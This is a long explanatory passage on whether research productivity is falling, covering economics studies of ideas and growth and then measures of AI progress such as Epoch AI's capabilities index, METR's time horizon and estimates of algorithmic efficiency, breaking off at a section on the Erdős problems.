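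Whether progress is measured in absolute or percentage terms matters a great deal for chips, where each unit of effort added far more transistors in 2014 than in 1971. It matters much less for corn. Yields only about doubled while effort rose 23-fold, so each researcher added less in both bushels and percentage terms. Corn seed is therefore better evidence than chips, the more famous example, that ideas have become harder to find.

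In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) object that Bloom and colleagues compare each year's growth with the same year's research, even though research can take decades to affect a harvest. If research effort grew at a steady pace, a constant delay would change the measured level of research productivity but not its trend. Their point that knowledge loses value is more damaging. If pests adapt to a resistant variety of wheat, breeders need new varieties just to maintain yields, and that work doesn't appear as growth.

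### Older inventors and older prizes

The economist Benjamin Jones proposed in 2009 that discovery gets harder because people have more to learn before they can contribute. He called this the burden of knowledge. Inventors were receiving their first patents at a later age and working in larger teams, as one would expect if each person needed longer to reach the frontier and could master less of it.

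A new theory can reduce the burden by making some old knowledge unnecessary. In 1925, a student who hadn't mastered the older theory of the atom was at little disadvantage in learning quantum mechanics. Jones and Bruce Weinberg later found that physicists of that era did their prize-winning work unusually young. The burden can therefore drop sharply in a field that replaces its foundations, even if the average across fields has grown for a century.

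Patrick Collison, an entrepreneur, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist, tried to measure the importance of discoveries by showing scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field and asking which was more important. Clancy, in *Science is getting harder*, gives the example of choosing between the Compton effect and giant magnetoresistance, an electrical effect used in computer disk drives. UnHerd reports that 93 physicists from leading departments took part. Collison and Nielsen then calculated how often each decade's discoveries were chosen over those of other decades.

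Physicists rated the discoveries of the 1910s to the 1930s highest, and their ratings for later decades never fully returned to that level. In chemistry and medicine, the ratings rose slightly after the Second World War. Because the number of scientists and their budgets had grown enormously, Collison and Nielsen concluded that science was producing much less progress for the money spent.

The survey did pick out the period of quantum mechanics, which counts in its favor, but the physicists already knew that period was famous. They had also learned the older discoveries as students and seen how much later work depended on them. The Nobel Prizes also leave out whole fields. No prize went to plate tectonics, and computer science has no prize category.

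Collison and Nielsen's results stop at the end of the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize by 2018, a shortage they consider suggestive in itself (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck*, 2018). Clancy finds a similar delay across the prizes. Before the 1970s, about 90 percent of awards went to work published in the previous twenty years, but by 2015 the figure was closer to 50 percent.

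Delays of this kind could equally mean that good discoveries outnumber the prizes. Each field gets one prize a year. If physicists make two prizeworthy discoveries a year, the backlog grows by one every year, and the committee can keep rewarding old work for decades. Horgan assumes, as do Collison and Nielsen, that the committee waits because recent work is less impressive. They may be right, but the delay is consistent with both explanations.

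### New fields, instruments and combinations

Karnofsky has argued that people who admire early innovators often underrate how easy their discoveries were. He compares innovation to mining, in which people dig out the most accessible ore first. Someone as able as Newton, born today, would find that others had already made Newton's discoveries. The shortage of modern Newtons therefore doesn't show that people have become less creative or that universities have got worse.

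This argument explains Dirac's remark about second-rate physicists rather well. In 1926 quantum mechanics was new, and for a few years any physicist could make discoveries in it because the easy ones were still available. The argument also implies that the outlook for rapid progress depends on how often someone opens a new field.

Robert Gordon and Tyler Cowen are the best-known economists on the pessimistic side. Gordon argues that computers changed life less than electricity and the combustion engine did, and that the faster productivity growth in the United States between 1996 and 2004 was temporary. Cowen wrote in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that America had eaten its low-hanging fruit. His subtitle adds that the country would "(eventually) feel better", so he didn't expect the slowdown to last.

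The economic historian Joel Mokyr replies that better instruments keep making new discoveries possible. Telescopes, microscopes and X-ray equipment let researchers observe things they could not have worked out by thought alone, and computers and gene sequencers now do the same. This agrees with Collins's account of research technologies and with Harwit's finding that astronomical discoveries follow new equipment. But new instruments tend to cost more than old ones, so discovery can continue while becoming steadily more expensive.

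New fields could also make up for exhausted ones. Suppose research productivity halves every ten years in each field, but researchers move to a fresh field every ten years. Someone who studied one field would see a steep decline, while productivity across all fields would rise and fall around the same average.

Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, looked for this pattern in economics itself. They used a program to sort more than 300,000 articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics, based on which words tend to appear together. Most topics took up a growing share of the literature, peaked and then declined, while new ones replaced them and the literature as a whole kept growing. Aghion and colleagues call this a constant "reset". Their count does not show whether economists learned as much from the newer topics as from the older ones. The number of authors grew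 by 4.7 percent a year and the number of papers by 3.2 percent, though part of the gap is due to authors publishing in a wider range of journals.

Bloom and colleagues argue that new fields have not made up for falling research productivity in old ones, because productivity also fell 41-fold across the whole American economy. They acknowledge that this argument would not hold if nearly all the extra researchers had gone into improving existing products, while the few who create new kinds of product remained as productive as before. They think this is unlikely, because a growing population should supply more people for both kinds of work.

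In 1998, Martin Weitzman made the most optimistic argument about the supply of ideas. New ideas often combine old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950, and a thousand make 499,500. Weitzman concluded that a society would run short of people and money to try the combinations long before it ran out of combinations.

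But most combinations are worthless, and the value of the best one is what matters. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, analyzed a case in which very good combinations are exponentially rare. The value of the best one then grows with the logarithm of the number of combinations. N ingredients have 2^N possible combinations, and the logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N, so doubling the number of ingredients only doubles the value of the best combination. Growth can therefore be slow and need ever more research even when the supply of combinations is practically unlimited.

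### Are ideas scarcer, or less rewarding?

The newest evidence challenges the assumption that growth measures ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked American patents to census records of all private employers from 1977 to 2021. Like Bloom and colleagues, they found that research spending had risen (about threefold in their data) while growth in sales per worker had stayed fairly flat. They then examined separately whether research still produced patents and whether patents were still associated with growth.

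Patents per dollar of research rose for firms as a whole, though not for companies listed on the stock market. Doubling research spending typically brought a firm about 20 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 39 percent more by the mid-2010s. The link between patents and growth also did not weaken. A firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster in the earliest period and 3.7 points faster in 2012 to 2017. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which discusses the paper's 2025 version, reports that firms also obtained about three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar as in 1977, according to the text-based measure by Kelly and colleagues.

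These results contradict Bloom and colleagues less than the titles suggest. In the equation above, with λ at 1, the number of new ideas per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β), while the growth rate per researcher is proportional to A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and the stock of ideas, A, quadruples, each researcher produces twice as many new ideas but adds half as much to the growth rate. Any β between 0 and 1 gives this combination of rising patents and falling research productivity.

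This can't explain the whole gap, because Bloom and colleagues estimate β at more than 3 for the American economy. Fort and colleagues find a drag on growth that affected patenting firms in general from the early 2000s on. Asterisk attributes slower growth to markets in which productive firms no longer take customers from unproductive ones. It takes the fall in the stock market's valuation of the average patent as a sign that firms earn less from good inventions. But investors might also value patents less because the inventions are less useful. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be benefiting less from each other's ideas, which would also be a decline in the value of ideas.

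Patent counts are also an imperfect measure of ideas. American courts made software much easier to patent in the 1990s, and firms now patent some things mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Fort and colleagues adjust for changes that affected every firm in the same period, but that adjustment would not remove the effect of a legal change that favoured software firms.

Other recent work has not settled the question. Aghion and colleagues cite a 2026 study of American manufacturers which found that the returns to a firm's research had risen since the late 1970s, but that knowledge was becoming obsolete faster. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five measures of research productivity and notes that they don't move together. The decline in the disruption index doesn't settle the question either, because its size is disputed. Research productivity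 is probably still falling if it means growth per unit of effort, but probably not if it means patents per dollar. The difference matters to a government deciding whether to pay for more researchers, human or artificial, because adding them would help much less if the obstacle is something other than a shortage of researchers, as EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out.

### What a new rapid period would look like

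Under the equation behind the pessimistic case, rapid periods can occur but are temporary. Suppose knowledge grows by 1.5 percent a year and effort by 5 percent, and a new instrument immediately triples α. Growth jumps to 4.5 percent. Because knowledge then accumulates faster, difficulty also rises faster, and growth falls to about 2.5 percent after ten years and 2.0 percent after twenty. Knowledge ends up about 39 percent higher than it would have been without the instrument. Growth would stay high only if such instruments kept arriving.

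A long decline in research productivity can include real improvements that last for years, as some of the data collected by Bloom and colleagues show. Research productivity in cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell. At the peak, each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, compared with just over one year in 2006. Productivity in new drugs fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007, then recovered to about a fifth of its 1970 level. In the whole economy, research productivity rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s.

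Even within one field, research productivity can fall while progress speeds up if many new researchers join, as in the battery example with four hundred researchers. An observer could miss such a rapid period without plotting growth and effort separately. Fundamental change can also be hard to see when growth is steady. Chip makers switched to copper wiring in the late 1990s, to transistors built as upright fins around 2011 and to extreme ultraviolet light around 2019, and these changes mainly kept an existing trend going.

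National growth figures are much less sensitive to progress in a single field. If a field makes up half a percent of the economy and its productivity growth rises from 2 to 20 percent a year, national growth rises by 0.09 percentage points, far too little to notice in ten-year averages. Some discoveries never appear in these figures. Philip Ball, writing in The New World, gives the examples of dark energy and the Higgs boson, which changed physics without affecting incomes.

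Some economic effects of discovery appear decades later. Physicists finished the foundations of quantum mechanics by 1928, and Bell Laboratories used the quantum theory of solids to help build the first transistor in 1947. Intel sold its first microprocessor in 1971, and American productivity growth sped up in about 1996, nearly seventy years after the physics. By then manufacturers were losing their lead in invention to firms in information and business services. Fort and colleagues find that manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent in the 2010s. Some of that shift probably happened because software became easier to patent, but computing had also spread through the economy. Its effect was clear in national growth figures for only about eight years.

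## How fast is AI advancing, and how much of it comes from new ideas?

Of the six criteria, speed is the easiest to measure in AI, because independent groups test most new models. The companies that build the best models publish little about what went into them, which makes return on effort one of the hardest. To measure speed, forecasters rely mainly on two data series, Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Both cover language models, which now also write programs and solve mathematical problems.

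### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because single benchmarks level off so quickly, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many of them into one scale. Their method gives each model an ability θ, and each benchmark a difficulty b and a slope a. It then looks for the values that best reproduce the known scores with the formula

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

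Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 140 should score 50 percent, and models at 150, 160 and 170 should score 73, 88 and 95 percent. Equal steps in ability therefore bring smaller and smaller gains in score near the top of a benchmark. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be placed on the same scale if other models were tested on both.

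According to Epoch AI, the index uses more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The table lists some of the record holders in Epoch's September 2026 data.

| Model | Released | Index | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 121–130 |
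| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133–138 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141–144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153–157 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159–166 |

OpenAI's o1 models were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Companies train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for correct results. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since these models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. Fourteen points is slightly more than the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

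The pace has been nearly constant since then. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Measuring from GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 gives 18 points a year, but that model had barely improved on GPT-5, so the higher rate mostly reflects the choice of starting point rather than a new acceleration.

Rates of progress on this scale are less certain than rankings. If one model beats another on nearly every test, any sensible method will rank it higher, but the size of the gap depends on the formula. A formula based on a different curve could stretch part of the scale, so that a straight trend would no longer be straight.

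### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI ability in a unit that is easy to understand, the time a task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR hires skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each model six attempts at every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

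The horizon measures how long tasks take people, though people often misread it as how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than humans. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than someone who already knows the code.

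METR (2026) calculated that the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, or grown about 3.6-fold a year. More recent growth is faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the same data, estimates it at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

Part of this speed-up may come from the tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easier range between about 2023 and early 2025, so their horizons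 would have grown quickly in those years even if the models had improved at a steady rate. This can't explain the growth since then, because their horizons were already beyond that range.

By 2026 the strongest models succeeded at nearly all of METR's tasks. With so few failures, it is hard to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and small choices in the analysis start to matter. In March, correcting one statistical mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent (METR 2026). In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

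In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's tests in November to include much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The time horizon therefore measures work that a computer can check, and it may be a poor guide to progress on other work.

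Naam makes a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares METR's benchmark trend with data on the real research tasks that OpenAI's staff give to AI agents, which are models that carry out several steps on their own. He finds that the length of the tasks agents could complete with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend would predict.

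Models' level in practice is certainly lower than on benchmarks, but how fast it is growing depends on which figures one uses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 percent. Fitting a curve like METR's to each month's two success rates gives a 50 percent horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2 hours and 10 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. This is very rough, because each curve rests on only two points and the March value lies outside the range of the data. Still, it suggests that benchmarks overstate what models can do in practice more than they overstate the rate of improvement.

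### A step, a steeper slope, or both?

The equation that separates a jump from a change in growth rate can use the index directly, because the index already behaves like a logarithm. On any one benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds of a right answer by a fixed amount. On Epoch AI's fitted lines, the old trend rose by 6.4 points a year (b) and had reached 132.6 when OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024. The new trend begins at 137.3, a jump of 4.7 points (d), and rises by 14.2 points a year, 7.8 more than before (c). After about seven months, the faster growth had added more to the index than the jump had, and by June 2026 it had added nearly three times as much.

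By this test, AI capability jumped in 2024 and has grown faster since. However, analysts may have chosen the date after seeing the chart. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by only 40 percent, that October.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) guards against hindsight better. It fits eight curves to the earlier part of each series, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a fixed date, and checks how well each predicts the next six months. It then adds the next result and repeats the test. On the index, METR's horizon and a combined score for mathematics, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several smoothly rising curves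 did nearly as well, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its exact size or shape.

A fourth series, WeirdML, showed no speed-up; a single straight line fitted its results best. It tests whether models can write working machine-learning code in at most five submissions, without outside tools. Epoch gives two possible explanations. The series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change. Or companies may not have aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work. If so, the other three series are weaker evidence of a general speed-up, because they rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers.

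Later results provide a small test of the April report's claim. The record was 158.6 in March 2026. At the old pace it would have reached about 160.2 by 9 June, and at the new pace about 162.2. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, but the uncertainty range for its score includes both predictions.

Progress at Anthropic may have sped up a second time. METR spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing staff. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimates an overall speed-up of about two times, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR would accept anything from 1.3 to 3. METR also cautioned that progress from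 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show a one-time jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. Epoch's public scores for Anthropic's models are consistent with a one-time jump. They rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5. If the second period ends twelve days earlier, at Claude Opus 4.8, the rate is only 16 points a year. A single strong model accounts for most of the apparent speed-up, and the evidence for a lasting one comes from models that outsiders cannot test.

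### How much comes from better methods?

Return on effort depends on how much of this speed came from better methods and how much from more computing. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method matches last year's best score with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled.

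Early estimates came from image recognition. According to Epoch AI, Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. The weakness of such estimates is that they depend on the target chosen. New methods seem to have contributed little if an old method can reach the target with a bit more compute, but they get nearly all the credit if the target is so hard that the old method might never reach it.

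Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the first careful estimate for language models. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They then fitted formulas for how prediction improves with model size and the amount of data, allowing the same resources to achieve more each year. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. This is an efficiency gain of 2.8-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. They also found that growth in compute contributed more to progress than better methods did.

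*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, compares this figure with two others that look similar at first. One is a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the other is an estimate of about threefold a year based on the prices of openly available models. The guess adds little support, but the price estimate adds some because it uses different data.

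Newer estimates of efficiency gains are higher and less certain. Those in the December 2025 paper behind the capabilities index are above earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. In a separate review, Epoch AI concludes that the compute needed for a given ability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions can change an estimate by almost a factor of ten.

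The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a line through the models that reached each level with the least compute between 2023 and 2025, and finds that the compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. This is catch-up progress, meaning how much less compute it takes to match what an existing model can do. A developer who is catching up can train on a stronger model's answers or tune a small model to well-known benchmarks, and neither helps anyone go beyond the best model. Reasoning models also use extra compute when they answer, which training compute doesn't include.

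Yearly growth in compute and yearly gains in efficiency multiply, so one can compare their contributions by taking logarithms, which add. If compute grows fivefold a year, close to its long-run rate for leading models, and efficiency grows threefold, the combined growth is fifteenfold. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for ln 3/(ln 5 + ln 3), or 41 percent, of that growth.

| Efficiency gain a year | Basis | Compute needed halves every | Efficiency's share |
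|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | Low end for 2012–2023 | 14 months | 27% |
| 3-fold | Close to the central estimate for 2012–2023 | 7.6 months | 41% |
| 6-fold | Within the range of newer estimates | 4.6 months | 53% |
| 16-fold | Low end for catch-up progress | 3 months | 63% |
| 60-fold | High end for catch-up progress | 2 months | 72% |

Better methods account for roughly two fifths to half of the growth, according to estimates for the frontier. Both that share and the rest are substantial, but the evidence is too weak to say which is larger.

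The same calculation shows how surprising METR's finding about Anthropic is. METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. Suppose compute had been growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, for combined growth of 15-fold. Progress 1.9 times as fast means combined growth of 15^1.9, or about 172-fold a year. If compute still grows fivefold, efficiency must be rising about 34-fold. With a speed-up of 1.3, the low end of METR's range, efficiency would need to rise about sevenfold. These figures assume that a point on the index always takes the same multiple of compute and efficiency, which is doubtful. But they mean that either Anthropic's methods are improving much faster than the older estimates implied, or its index overstates the speed-up.

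### Why the split is not clean

Some ideas help more when more compute is available. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. By contrast, replacing a common training procedure with a newer one gave about the same gain at every scale.

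Researchers published the transformer in 2017, but its measured advantage kept growing as companies trained larger models. Suppose, for illustration, that the advantage grows with the 0.2 power of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, efficiency then appears to rise by 5^0.2, or 1.38-fold a year, even if nobody has a new idea. Out of a measured threefold gain, that leaves 2.2-fold for new ideas, and their share of the combined growth in compute and efficiency falls from 41 to 29 percent. With any positive exponent, the usual accounting credits ideas with some of what larger budgets achieved. A small laboratory may therefore have gained much less from the last ten years of ideas than the headline figures suggest.

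Finding ideas also takes compute. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the clever methods would not exist if computing had stayed as expensive as it was. Researchers find what works by trial and error, and they would have run fewer trials if each had cost more. It is hard to test whether this is true of most methods, because nobody can rerun history with expensive computers. But the accounting includes only the compute used to train the models and leaves out the many experiments that led to the method.

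Epoch AI suspects that better training data, rather than better algorithms, explains most of the gain. Finding out which data help depends partly on new ideas, but companies can also buy data or pay experts to write it, which is more effort rather than a new idea.

### Has research productivity risen?

Measured by the index, output grew by 6.4 points a year in the first period and 14.2 in the second, or 2.2 times as fast. The midpoints of the two periods are about 17 months apart, so research productivity rose only if research effort grew less than 2.2-fold over those 17 months, or less than about 1.8-fold a year.

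Effort almost certainly grew faster than that. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would have risen about ninefold between the two midpoints, and productivity measured against it would have fallen by a factor of about four. The fall would be smaller measured against money, because computing gets cheaper. Nobody outside the companies has good figures for their research spending, but the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, is a rough guide. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year against OpenAI's three- to fourfold, became a larger part of the total. Even the slowest of these rates is well above 1.8-fold.

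AI therefore probably resembles Moore's law in that its rapid progress depends on rapidly rising effort. Efficiency gains of threefold a year or more are very fast by the standards of most technologies, but the field now uses far more resources to get them.

The Anthropic result would be different if it holds up. In the economists' equation, steadily growing effort leads to steady progress. A doubling of the pace without faster growth in training compute would therefore suggest that something has made the effort more effective, as a new scientific instrument does. METR's best guess is that AI tools account for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up, though CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* notes that METR considers that figure uncertain.

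But running these tools also takes compute, which belongs in the divisor. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, 62 percent more than in September. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000 a year. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, but a measure of effort that counts only researchers or only final training runs would leave out this cost entirely.

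For the closed models of 2026, outsiders usually don't know how many operations the training took, how these were split between learning from text and reinforcement learning, or how much compute went into failed experiments. They also lack figures for data purchases and research staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR saw some of this information at Anthropic, but that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as admitting "We redacted a lot". He argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public with a conclusion it can't check.

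An experiment could settle more than any of these estimates. An AI company could train a model with its 2024 methods and a 2026 budget, then compare it with its current best, much as ImageNet's organisers reran an old program on new data. Only a few companies could afford this, and each would be spending a very large sum on a model it expected to be worse than its current one.

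## Are the recent advances in AI fundamental?

We can know how fast AI is advancing, and why, without knowing whether the advances are broad and deep. People usually judge breadth and depth long afterward. Ten years ago, Karnofsky tried to judge both for AI and published his reasons.

### A judgement from 2016

In May 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more. He defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He found expert surveys and trend lines of little use, so he looked at how the field was making progress.

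Many people Karnofsky spoke to assumed that every skill would need its own method, so that a program for reading scientific papers would have little in common with one for designing experiments. Others expected a few general methods to handle nearly everything. He thought that most of AI's history fitted the first view, but that recent results with deep learning supported the second.

He then asked what kinds of reasoning people could do that AI could not. Three researchers he knew well, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, were making a list, and three others later joined them. Their discussions persuaded him that the list might not be long, that several items might share a solution, and that none clearly required decades of trial and error. One to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough.

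This reasoning has held up well. Karnofsky named unsupervised learning, or learning from unlabelled data, as a problem that might slow the field dramatically. Language models largely avoided this problem by learning to predict the next word in ordinary text, which needs no labels. He also understood that logical reasoning was hard to combine with deep learning, but models now write proofs that a computer can check line by line. Large language models and the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models are reasonable candidates for two of his breakthroughs.

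His forecast runs until 2036, so it is still open. AI could meet his definition by, for example, doing most of the full-time jobs of 2016 at a similar cost, which it can't do yet. Whatever happens, a single outcome will be weak evidence about whether his probability of "at least 10 percent" was right.

The bigger weakness is that he didn't publish the list of open problems. He admitted that his main advisers were friends who were early in their careers and not a representative sample. If he had published a dated list, anyone could now check which problems researchers have solved, without having to trust the people who drew it up.

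### One method, many tasks

Deep learning systems differ in design but share a training procedure. A neural network is a long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The training program measures how wrong the network's output is, which gives an error L, and then changes each weight w to

w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this with new examples until the error stops falling. The procedure is the same whether the examples are photographs, sentences or proteins.

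Speech recognition was one of the first uses. On a standard set of telephone conversations, neural networks cut the error rate from about 24 percent to 16 percent in 2011, and to about 8 percent by 2015, according to Karnofsky. The table lists some later uses and what researchers had to add for each.

| Year | Task | Type of network | What researchers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Recognising images | Convolutional | Filters that look for one pattern all over a picture |
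| 2016 | Playing Go | Convolutional | A search through possible moves, and games against itself |
| 2017 | Translation | Transformer | Pairs of translated sentences |
| 2020 | Protein structure | Related to the transformer | Data on similar proteins, and the geometry of molecules |
| 2021 | Programming | Transformer | Large amounts of public code |
| 2024 | Mathematics | Transformer | Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers |

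The third column shows how far the methods have converged. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, and by 2020 they had found it could recognise pictures if they cut each picture into small squares and treated the squares like words. The protein system needed much more specialised design than the programming system, so it is weaker evidence for a general method.

For most of this period, one method produced many separate systems, but now a single model can also do many of the tasks. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematical version of the capabilities index in September 2026, but scored 164 on the software version, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. If the software index rises about as fast as the main one, that gap equals less than three months of progress.

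Deep learning has spread furthest where researchers had a great deal of data or an automatic way to score results, which fits Donoho's explanation of its success. For protein structures, they had about 170,000 examples that laboratories had determined over half a century. Researchers working on household robots have neither, and the robots are still clumsy. Deep learning easily meets the breadth criterion, but in a different way from quantum mechanics. Physicists applied one equation to atoms, molecules and metals, whereas AI researchers apply one training procedure and get a new set of weights for each problem, which they must test from scratch.

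### Tests that models used to fail

The clearest old problems for judging the depth of AI's recent advances are tasks that researchers had identified as hard before any program could do them.

In mid-2024, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote and kept secret. GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems (13 percent) in October 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored about 98 percent on a corrected set of 43 in September 2026.

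OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* discloses, has access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. This access can't explain the whole rise in scores, because a model that misses only one problem must have solved nearly all of the problems Epoch AI held back. But the problems already had answers, so the benchmark can't show whether a model can discover anything new.

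The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system learns rules it has not seen before. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver gets a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. The best models scored below 5 percent when the test appeared in March 2025 and had passed 50 percent by the end of that year. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them, while the best model scored 0.5 percent when the test launched in March 2026.

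*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two scores for the model from the same day six months later, 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can see of earlier moves. The second harness used OpenAI's own features for managing that record. The lower score is the right one for measuring progress, because the standard harness is the same for every company's model. The higher score shows what the model can do with better help in remembering. Both scores are far above the earlier 0.5 percent.

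### The Erdős problems

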